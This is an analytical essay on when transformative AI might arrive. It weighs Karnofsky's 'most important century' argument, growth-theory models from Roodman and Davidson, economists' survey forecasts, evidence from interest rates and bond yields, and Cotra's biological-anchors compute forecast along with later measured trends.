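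He also thought that people who reasoned from the details of a technology had lately made better predictions than people who trusted broad historical trends. His examples were the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He had checked this only informally. He also said that superforecasters, people with proven records on short-range questions, did not share many of his new views.

### The weaker claim about lifetimes

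The hinge argument relies on the fact that only one century can be the most important. But there can be more than one transformative change, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions show. If AI transformed the world in 2060 and a greater change followed in 2400, transformative AI would still have arrived within the lifetimes of people alive today, even though this century would not be the most important.

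Karnofsky did not insist that this is the most important century either. In his Cold Takes post *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, he explained that he had chosen the phrase largely as a wake-up call about the stakes. He made a weaker claim to 80,000 Hours, saying that this century is at least "very high up there on the list."

A skeptic could answer that transformative AI can arrive for the first time in only one century, so the long count still applies. But nobody could have built it before there were computers, and inventions tend to come when people are working on them. The record of effort is a better starting point than the whole of human history, and it gives a much higher prior. These are the Bayes factors that each claim would need:

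| Claim | Starting probability | Target | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential people | 1 in 100 million | 10% | about 10 million |
| This is the most important century | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | about 180 |
| AGI by 2100, from Davidson's low estimate | 5% | 50% | 19 |
| AGI by 2100, from Davidson's central estimate | 20% | 50% | 4 |

MacAskill doubted that informal arguments about the long-term future deserved much more weight than one good clinical trial, which he gave a factor of 3. That factor raises 1 in 1,000 to only 0.3%, but it raises Davidson's 20% to 43%. MacAskill gave these arguments so little weight because they generally did not rest on data or trends. Forecasts of AI can draw on both, so the factor of 4 needed to raise Davidson's 20% to 50% is a modest requirement. Reaching Karnofsky's two thirds by 2100 would take a factor of 8. The claim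 about lifetimes therefore needs good but not extraordinary evidence, unless one thinks Davidson's prior is far too high.

### Few forecasters and no field of experts

Other doubts are about the forecasters. Karnofsky described a skeptic who can't assess the arguments, distrusts the small, insular group making them, and thinks they look like a story that smart people tell themselves about their place in history. This skeptic would rather wait for a mature field of hundreds or thousands of experts to reach the kind of consensus that exists on climate change. Karnofsky sympathized with everything except the waiting, and gave three replies.

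The first was that there may not be time. He feared that AI could resemble the COVID-19 pandemic in slow motion, where institutions have good reason early on to expect something big but aren't used to acting on that kind of reasoning.

His second reply was that publicity is the best way to find a flaw. He and his colleagues had discussed the ideas with AI researchers and economists, but could not state them precisely enough for anyone to refute. So they wrote the technical reports and commissioned outside reviews. He thought the hypothesis had survived, and he came to believe it more strongly.

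Finally, he argued that people who ignore every idea that lacks a consensus will never be among the first to notice something enormous. Somebody may live in the most important century, and a good way of reasoning should not prevent them from realizing it.

Only the second reply bears on how probable the forecast is. The first and third are reasons to prepare in case it is true. Nuño Sempere questions the second in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. Sempere, who belonged to the forecasting group Samotsvety, observed that a small, intelligent community had spent years developing arguments about AGI while no comparable group had looked for arguments against. People who find the idea absurd usually work on something else, so the published debate can look one-sided even to a fair-minded reader, as a debate about Christianity might if most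 of the full-time participants were apologists.

The philosopher Philip Trammell described how a long argument can mislead the people who believe it, in a post that the *Wild and wacky claims* essay discusses. Suppose an argument has ten steps and a tenth of the remaining audience rejects it at each one. Only 35% accept the conclusion, yet whichever step a skeptic objects to, 90% of the people who considered that step think the skeptic is wrong. The believers can therefore answer every critic to their own satisfaction and still be a minority. Trammell thought that the number of people who had dropped out was itself evidence.

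Sempere distrusted social pressure too. He noted that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, often became more worried about AI, and he suspected that isolation from their usual company was part of the reason. But he was mainly criticizing very high estimates of the risk of catastrophe, such as 80% by 2070. He gave about a 40% chance that advanced, power-seeking AI would be feasible and affordable by 2070, while Karnofsky's figures imply about 54% for transformative AI by that year. These estimates are for different things, but lowering 54% to 40% would only change the claim from slightly probable to slightly improbable, and would not make it absurd.

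The story may also appeal to people because it flatters them. The *Wild and wacky claims* essay suggests that young idealists looking for a purpose might accept it because living at the decisive moment is exciting. That is a reason to check the arguments carefully, though an exciting forecast can still be correct.

People also had a financial reason to agree. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions about funding and talent based on the hypothesis. The critical essay's acknowledgments list Open Philanthropy among its author's supporters, so the funding did not prevent dissent, but even this critic was not a complete outsider.

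Since 2021, forecasting panels, research institutes and economists have examined the question, so the objection that nobody outside the original circle has tested the forecasts is much weaker. The superforecasters' disagreement shows that outsiders can consider the question and reach a different answer. It also shows that the consensus Karnofsky's skeptic was waiting for has not arrived.

The people involved still overlap more than the number of institutes might suggest. MacAskill now works at Forethought, a research organization. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, an admiring summary of Forethought's work by someone who hoped to be hired there, mentions that it also employs Davidson. Forethought published MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and its page *William MacAskill* lists 2026 work on how an international project to build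 AGI should operate and how a global convention might govern what follows. Much of this work is about what to do if AGI comes soon, so it does less to test timelines than its volume implies.

Suspicion of self-interest has, if anything, grown, because some of the people making the claim now sell the technology. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, writes of "living through the singularity," a time of runaway change driven by AI. Clark also worries that commercial and national rivalry is crowding out concern for the survival of the species. Karnofsky warned in 2021 against relying only on the people who build AI to forecast it, comparing this to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. AI developers have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology and predicting its course are different skills.

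## Economic history, growth theory and market prices

Economists have less reason than AI developers to promote the technology, and they were studying how inventions affect growth long before AI existed. Most of their evidence is about how much AI could change the economy once somebody builds it, though some has also been used to estimate when that will happen.

Economic growth of a few percent a year is recent. As Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the world economy first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. Simply extending this pattern would put growth at 30% a year within decades.

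### Roodman's growth curve

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted an equation to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The oldest estimates are very rough. The first, $1.6 billion, is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

In its simplest form, the equation is:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is world output, dy/dt is how fast it is rising, s is a constant that scales the growth rate, and B measures how strongly that rate depends on the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows by a larger percentage each year.

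If B is above zero, output reaches infinity by a definite date. Suppose B is 1 and the economy is growing by 1% a year. Output doubles in 50 years, again in the next 25, and again in the next 12.5. The doublings continue without end, but all of them happen within 100 years. In general, output reaches infinity in 1/(B × the current growth rate) years.

On Roodman's fitted curve, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Those figures imply a B of about 0.56, so each doubling takes roughly two thirds as long as the one before. He also built a version with random shocks to allow for events like the fall of Rome and the Black Death. Its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Davidson gives the model's median date for explosive growth, the first year in which growth exceeds 30%, as 2043, with an 80% range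 of 2034 to 2065. The dates Karnofsky quoted run from this median to the late end of the range.

Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the equation stops working outside the conditions it describes, not as a literal prediction. For example, inventions take time to spread, and a delay of any length makes the projected output enormous but finite. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concluded that the economy's long-run path is unstable, and that if the old pattern continues, AI is the most plausible cause of the next growth explosion.

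This kind of curve has failed before. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

The recent slowdown is a more serious problem for the extrapolation than the infinity it predicts. Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and simulating what came next. If the model were right, actual output would be scattered high and low among the simulated paths. Instead, it was higher than in at least 90% of them in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and low at the four most recent dates, all since 1990. So the industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model predicts, and modern growth has been slower than it predicts. Davidson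 dates the start of the shortfall to about 1960.

The fitted curve implies growth of about 6% a year in 2019, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of only 3.7% a year. With B at 0.56, an economy growing at 3.7% is about 49 years from infinite output, compared with the 28 years that Roodman's median implied in 2019. If growth stays at 3.7%, infinite output will always be 49 years away. The curve can give a date only while growth is speeding up, and growth has not sped up for more than half a century, so the curve alone is poor evidence for a transformation in the 2040s.

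### Workers that can be copied

Davidson thinks the acceleration stopped because people began having fewer children. For most of history, more output meant more food and therefore more people. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. Ideas matter so much in this loop because everyone can use the same idea at once. In Roodman's example, an economy that doubles its workers, equipment and skills doubles its output. If it also doubles its level of technology, output rises fourfold. Investing the same share of that larger output triples every input in the next round, and output rises ninefold.

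From about 1880, people in the richest countries had smaller families as their incomes rose. Extra output raised incomes but no longer increased the population, which broke the feedback loop between output and population. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since then.

Most economists who write about the very long run instead describe a single jump around the industrial revolution. On that view, there was never a steady acceleration for AI to restart. As evidence for the loop, Davidson cites five regions that were cut off from each other for thousands of years. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE exactly matches their ranking by technology in 1500 CE. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Davidson thought the loop probably mattered a good deal but did not explain everything.

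AI could bring the loop back if it can replace human workers. Some of the output would be spent on more AI workers, which would produce more goods and ideas, raising output further. The economy could then add workers the way it adds factories, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up.

In a standard growth model, doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only about a quarter, because there are too few workers to run the extra machines. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, doubling the machines doubles output.

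Suppose that an AI worker costs $100,000, including its equipment, and produces $80,000 of output a year. Suppose also that a tenth of AI workers wear out each year and that their owners spend half of the output on new ones. The stock of AI workers then grows by 30% a year, even without new ideas. If each one cost twice as much, the stock would grow by only 10% a year. Growth therefore depends as much on what AI workers cost as on what they can do. Their own research could reduce that cost, and growth would then accelerate.

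Davidson concluded that explosive growth would require AI to speed up automation across a very wide range of work, including research and putting new technology into use. He gave at least a 30% chance that such AI would arrive in time to cause explosive growth this century, and at least a one-in-three chance that AI arriving in time would cause such growth. Multiplying these gives his overall estimate of more than 10%. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow as the population stops growing.

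The 30% comes from surveys and technical estimates of AI, so growth theory doesn't supply a date here either. But the models that best explain why rich economies have grown by 2% a year for 150 years also predict much faster growth if machines can replace people. That steady growth is therefore not a good reason to dismiss transformative AI.

### Bottlenecks and other limits

The main counterargument is that the tasks AI can't do will limit how much total output can grow. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI can do nine hours of it instantly. The worker can now do ten jobs in the time that one used to take, so output rises tenfold. But it can't rise any further until somebody finds a way to shorten the last hour, however good AI becomes at the other nine. If AI can do only half the job, output only doubles.

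The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. Once some work is automated cheaply, production is limited by the work people still do. Davidson discusses a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones in which automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. To keep growth at 30% a year in the ten-hour example, AI would have to automate 23% of the remaining human work every year.

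This is a good argument against endless acceleration, but a weaker one against a transformation. A tenfold rise in output would be far larger than the threefold rise of 1760 to 1840. It could sustain growth of 30% a year for almost nine years, or add nearly 5% a year for fifty. The argument also requires the leftover tasks to be essential. People may always want a human carer, but they can reorganize other work to avoid the slow step. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, adds that there would be pressure to automate the tasks that still need people, because those tasks would be holding everything else up.

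Another objection is that ideas are getting harder to find. For decades the number of researchers has grown exponentially, while the growth rate of income per person has only held steady. Davidson's models include this effect. If output has risen fourfold and research gets the same share of it, the next doubling of technology arrives sooner than the last as long as it takes less than four times the effort. A fixed number of human researchers would fall behind, but AI researchers could multiply along with the economy. Davidson found that, on plausible assumptions, growth still accelerates if AI can replace people in all jobs.

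Regulation and physical limits are harder to model. Governments may restrict AI, mines and power plants take years to build, and many experiments can't be hurried. Davidson put the chance that some such limit would prevent 30% growth at less than one half, though he had spent little time on the question. He noted that China's economy grew by 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, that some businesses grow by 30% a year, and that bacteria can double in ten minutes. None of these comparisons is close, because China could copy existing technology, a growing business can hire from the rest of the economy, and bacteria aren't subject to regulation. His better argument is that the rewards for removing obstacles would be huge, and that one country willing to remove them might be enough.

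Genewein and colleagues expect friction to bend any such curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity, but they say nobody knows when the bending would begin for AI that improves AI. This uncertainty matters more for the economy than the eventual ceiling, because a thirtyfold rise would change the world even if growth then leveled off.

### What economists expect

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ enormously, mostly because they assume different kinds of AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, working from the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4 could do with supporting software, estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points. Anton Korinek modeled an economy after AGI and found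 that productivity growth could exceed 18% a year, with wages collapsing unless governments redistributed income. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and gave about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labor is developed.

These figures conflict less than they appear to. Acemoglu forecasts what firms will gain from automating a limited set of tasks, so his figure implies little about AI that can do nearly all tasks. Korinek's figure applies to a world that already has AGI and is not an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

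Karger and colleagues tried to separate the two questions by asking people to forecast the American economy under three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can write a literature review and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all five-day programming jobs and help run laboratories. In the rapid scenario, which is close to PASTA with capable robots added, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and can cut years of research to months or days.

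The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The figures below are each group's median forecasts of annual growth, first for the five years to 2030 and then for the five years to 2050:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 2.0%, 2.0% | 2.6%, 2.8% | 3.3%, 3.5% | 2.5%, 2.5% |
| 52 AI specialists | 2.3%, 2.6% | 3.0%, 4.0% | 3.7%, 5.3% | 2.5%, 3.0% |
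| 38 superforecasters | 2.2%, 2.2% | 2.6%, 2.6% | 3.7%, 4.0% | 2.5%, 2.5% |
| 401 members of the public | 2.0%, 2.2% | 2.7%, 3.0% | 3.5%, 4.5% | 2.4%, 3.0% |

The AI specialists were 27 people from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy. Not everyone answered every question. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate one 47%. The other groups gave the rapid scenario between 13% and 18%.

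No group's median forecast is close to 30% growth, even in the rapid scenario. In that scenario, the economists' median range for 2050 is 1% to 7%, with a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7%. The top of the AI specialists' range is 9.3%. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

The economists' most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. The economists also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips, and some thought that rapid progress could bring social unrest or a catastrophe that would shrink the economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, some of the people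 who forecast the fastest growth instead doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure, since it is unclear whether economic activity in space would count.

The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is cautious. After 25 years of growth at about 3.4% a year, the economy would be roughly 40% larger than in the slow scenario, where it grows at 2%. In the ten-hour example, AI could produce that gain by freeing three of the ten hours, or slightly more to offset the smaller workforce the economists also predicted. Yet the scenario assumes that AI would by then have been better than people at most tasks for twenty years. The forecast makes sense if firms and governments take decades to use what AI can do. But earlier technologies spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories and offices around them, and AI of this kind could do much of the redesigning.

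Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited to take the survey finished it. The researchers suggested that respondents may have kept their answers too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Open Philanthropy funded the study, but the results give little support to its earlier reports.

Davidson cites an earlier survey in which every economist thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year until 2100. The survey gave them no information about AI, and he suspected that they might have answered differently if it had described advanced AI. The new survey did describe it, and most economists still expected ordinary growth rates. This is substantial evidence against explosive growth by 2050. It is weaker evidence against the arrival of advanced AI, to which the same economists gave a one-in-seven chance by 2030.

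### The argument from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that interest rates should reveal whether investors expect transformative AI, because investors lose money if they are wrong, while survey forecasters lose little. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to die in a catastrophe also have little reason to save. In both cases fewer people lend, so interest rates rise.

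A standard formula expresses this:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and g is the expected growth of consumption. ρ (rho) measures how much people prefer having things now, and it rises with the risk that they won't be alive later. θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the real interest rate is 3% if everyone expects growth of 2%, and 31% if everyone expects growth of 30%.

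Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post. They thought that either investors were right and transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in the next 30 to 50 years, or investors were badly underestimating the chance that it would.

The argument is strongest against people who are nearly certain that transformative AI will arrive soon. Suppose a 30-year bond would yield 3% if transformative AI were ruled out, and that its final payment would be worth nothing to the holder in a transformed or ruined world. A 10% chance of such a world before the bond matures should raise the yield by only about 0.35 percentage points, which would be hard to distinguish from the other influences on bond prices. A 50% chance should raise it by about 2.3 points. That is an upper limit, because the payment would keep some value in a milder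 transformation. Low rates are therefore some evidence against Karnofsky's estimate of a 50% chance by 2060, but hardly any against a 10% chance.

The link between growth and interest rates is also looser than the formula suggests. Several earlier studies, mostly using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship. Newer work by Chow and colleagues found that countries with faster growth, or higher expected growth, tend to have higher medium-term real rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. This matters because people who expect to afford more of today's goods have a reason to borrow now, while people who expect cures and inventions that don't exist yet may prefer to save for them.

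Another reply is that investors who believe in transformative AI can't easily profit from it. They couldn't collect their winnings if AI killed everyone, and the winnings would matter less if it made everyone rich. This is only partly convincing, because an investor who bets against long-term bonds can profit before AI arrives, as soon as enough other investors change their minds. A rise of two percentage points in yields cuts the price of a 30-year bond with a single final payment by almost half. But the investor might have to keep paying for a losing position for many years first, and few funds have clients who would wait that long.

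*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields change when investors get news about AI. The current version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the formula, yields should rise if such releases made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. Instead, yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for AGI earlier.

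The simplest reading is that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth. If θ is 2, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it could have lowered the yearly chance investors assigned to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither change is what one would expect if investors were becoming more convinced of an AI boom or an AI disaster.

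Economists have proposed several reasons why bond yields could fall even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. AI profits may go mainly to wealthy households, which save a large share of their income and buy safe bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that the falling yields are evidence against such growth. In their account, which Andrews and Farboodi summarize, faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

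In Maresca's models, expectations of transformative AI can either raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to be rich when AI arrives, because their wealth at that point determines how much AI labor they control. This competition pushes interest rates up well before the technology exists. In Maresca's later work, good news about AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets, and yields on safe bonds can fall even though expected growth for the whole economy rises.

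The finding itself is also somewhat fragile. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so the periods around them overlap heavily, and many other things moved bond prices in those years. After a correction for testing many kinds of bond, the results for the 15 trading days on either side of a release remained statistically significant at the 5% level in one test and the 10% level in another, but the results for 30 days did not. A follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. A general change in beliefs about the pace of AI would not obviously produce opposite movements.

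Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, since news about it seems to move the yields of bonds with no direct connection to AI. This is a reasonable reading, but we can't yet infer from bond yields what investors think AI will do, let alone when. Corporate spending may give a different signal. They cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter in which big technology firms' investment in AI implies high expected growth, though with great uncertainty.

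## Computing power and comparisons with the brain

Technology firms spend much of their AI investment on computing power, or compute. If transformative AI takes a certain amount of compute to train, and the amount that firms can afford grows at a steady rate, a forecaster can calculate when they will be able to afford enough. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, which she released in 2020 in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines*.

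Cotra asked when an AI project might be able to afford to train a "transformative model," meaning a single model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual guide to Cotra's report, divides this into two questions, which are how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020 and when somebody could pay for that many.

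She focused on compute because a lack of it seemed to be what held AI back. Many of the methods that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old, and they began to beat their rivals only when researchers could run them on much bigger computers. Compute is also easier to count than ideas or data.

### Six comparisons with biology

The calculation starts with the speed of the brain. Cotra's central estimate was about 10^15 operations a second, though the evidence from neuroscience would allow figures a hundred times higher or lower. To get from a speed to the total needed for training, she used six comparisons, or anchors:

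| Anchor | Comparison | Median operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
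| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our ancestry | 10^41 | 10% |
| None | All six are much too low | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor treats a person's first 32 years, or about a billion seconds, as the training run. At about 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in that time. Cotra raised the median to 10^28, because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and because 10^24 would imply that systems built before 2020 were already close to transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any moment since the first neurons evolved, each with the computing speed of a nematode worm.

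The neural network anchors have most of the weight. They assume a model that works about as fast as the brain, and they use experiments on existing models to estimate how many examples it would have to learn from. The total is then:

operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

A model that performs 10^16 operations per second of experience and learns from 10^13 examples of 1,000 seconds each would need 10^32 operations to train. Cotra called the length of an example the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to find out whether a change has made the model better or worse. This takes about a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that plans a research program. Cotra considered the effective horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her report. It differs from the time horizon, which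 is the length of task that a finished model can complete.

The genome anchor also assumes a model as fast as the brain, but with far fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It requires long horizons, because evolution selects genomes only through how well the organisms carrying them survive and reproduce.

The running total of the weights, counted from the top of the table, passes 50% in the medium-horizon row. This puts the middle of Cotra's estimate near 3 × 10^34 operations, about a hundred billion times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

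Roodman reviewed a draft and objected to its "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors, according to the forum post *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. In Bayesian reasoning, two bell-shaped estimates of the same quantity combine into a single estimate between them. If one anchor gives 10^30 and another 10^36, each with a standard error of two orders of magnitude, treating them as two measurements of the same quantity would give 10^33, with an error of only 1.4 orders. Cotra's mixture keeps both possibilities and the wide gap between them. Her choice seems better here because the anchors are rival theories. If the right comparison is either childhood or evolution, there is no reason to favor a number halfway between them.

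### What a project could afford

Cotra forecast the other half of the calculation by multiplying three trends:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain

She estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020, so a billion dollars would buy 10^26. If researchers then found an algorithm that needed half as many operations for the same result, the same money would buy as much training as 2 × 10^26 operations would have provided with the old algorithm.

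She assumed that from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. The price of compute would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year.

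Cotra's model gave a chance of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the near future, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and too low for the distant future, when researchers would probably have found other ways to build it.

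Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important reason was that she no longer thought it required a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. Automating most of AI research would be enough, she now thought, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. This also made the short-horizon anchor more plausible, because programming gives quick feedback.

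A dollar in 2020 also bought nearly ten times as much compute as she had assumed, a difference equal to about two and a half years of growth at the rates in her model.

### Why the yearly chance falls later

An example with invented figures shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose transformative AI needs eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training run of 2026. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it reaches that level in 2034. If growth slows to twofold a year after 2030, the remaining four orders of magnitude take about 13 years, and the date becomes 2043.

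Nobody knows the size of the gap. Suppose a forecaster thinks it is anywhere from zero to twelve orders of magnitude, with every size equally likely. The chance of reaching the target in a given year is then the share of those twelve orders gained that year, which is about 8% a year up to 2030 and 2.5% a year afterward. The forecaster would put the chance of reaching the target at 33% by 2030, 58% by 2040 and 84% by 2050.

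Many forecasters put much of their probability in the next few years and a lower yearly chance after that because compute is growing unusually fast. Each year of growth now covers more of the amounts of compute that might be enough for transformative AI than a year in the 2040s will. Forecasters don't have to believe that the near future is special in any other way.

In 2022, Cotra gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and 60% by 2050, so her yearly chance fell from almost 4% in the late 2030s to 1% in the 2040s. When a commenter found the drop surprisingly steep, she replied that the boom in spending could not last unless it led to transformative AI, though she was unsure of the timing. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that the growth of compute would start slowing within about four years. Forecasters should assume a sharp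 slowdown at a particular date only if they are fairly sure of that date. Averaging over several possible dates would make the yearly chance fall more gradually.

### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the number of operations in a brain gives no information about when somebody will discover how to build AI, and that evolution and engineers work so differently that there is no reason for their requirements to match. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of the forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to airplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 but many people could in 1920.

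One reply is that the forecast depends very little on the brain's exact speed. Cotra's anchors cover 13 orders of magnitude, so a hundredfold error in that speed would change the date by about five years at the growth rates she assumed, and by two years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Anyone who makes this reply partly concedes Yudkowsky's point, because the brain then gives only a rough idea of the scale.

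Progress since 2020 has come largely from scaling up the kind of system Cotra had in mind, which supports her on that part of the dispute. But events have also supported Yudkowsky's argument that 2050 was too late. He argued that either existing methods would succeed sooner or people would find better ones before then, and it now looks likely that existing methods will succeed sooner.

Others doubted that compute was what limited progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the report was an elaborate way of assuming that computers would keep getting cheaper, because if they do, the amount of compute people can afford will eventually pass any anchor. That is true, but the report was meant to estimate when this would happen, which depends on the size of the anchor. His broader worry, that a complicated model might depend on one or two poorly researched numbers, proved correct.

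The rate of algorithmic progress mattered most, but Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source, the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. She assumed a slower doubling, every two to three years, because a narrow test with a clear score is easier to improve on than the broad abilities of a transformative model.

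Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between tasks. Researchers have already found most of the gains on easy tasks, which by then included image recognition, so progress is slow there and faster on hard tasks.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out in an early critique that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. Using a range for each would have widened the forecast and raised the probability of early dates.

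### What happened after 2020

In 2025 John Crox compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's measurements. Astral Codex Ten gives the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson, who built a later version of the model, had expected. The first row below follows from the other two:

| Growth per year | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
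| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute. They did not allow for longer training runs, but their error about algorithms was much larger. Over six years, growth of 1.3-fold a year compounds to a factor of about 5, and growth of threefold a year to a factor of about 730.

Davidson's 2023 version included the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, and gave a median date of 2043. When Crox put Epoch's measured rates into it, the median date moved to 2030.

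A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Growth of 10.7-fold a year since then would put the largest runs of 2026 at about 5 × 10^29 by the standard of 2020's algorithms. The middle column below continues that rate, and the last one lets it fall after 2030 to the 2.5-fold that Cotra originally assumed:

| Anchor | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth | Year reached if growth slows after 2030 |
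|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2024 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 2028 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2029 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2031 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 2033 | 2038 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2048 |

Even the evolution anchor, which looked absurdly demanding in 2020, falls within the expected lifetimes of most people alive today. The dates are less certain than the table suggests. They assume that algorithmic gains measured on current models carry over fully to a transformative one, and they leave out Cotra's limits on how far algorithms can improve. The lifetime anchor has already failed, since nobody had automated science by 2024. That should make us slightly more cautious about assuming that transformative AI will arrive once the other anchors are reached.

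Raw compute has become a poorer guide to ability. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and many far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is at most about 300 times GPT-3's total, so most of the improvement since GPT-3 must have come from using compute better. But finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas on models of a useful size.

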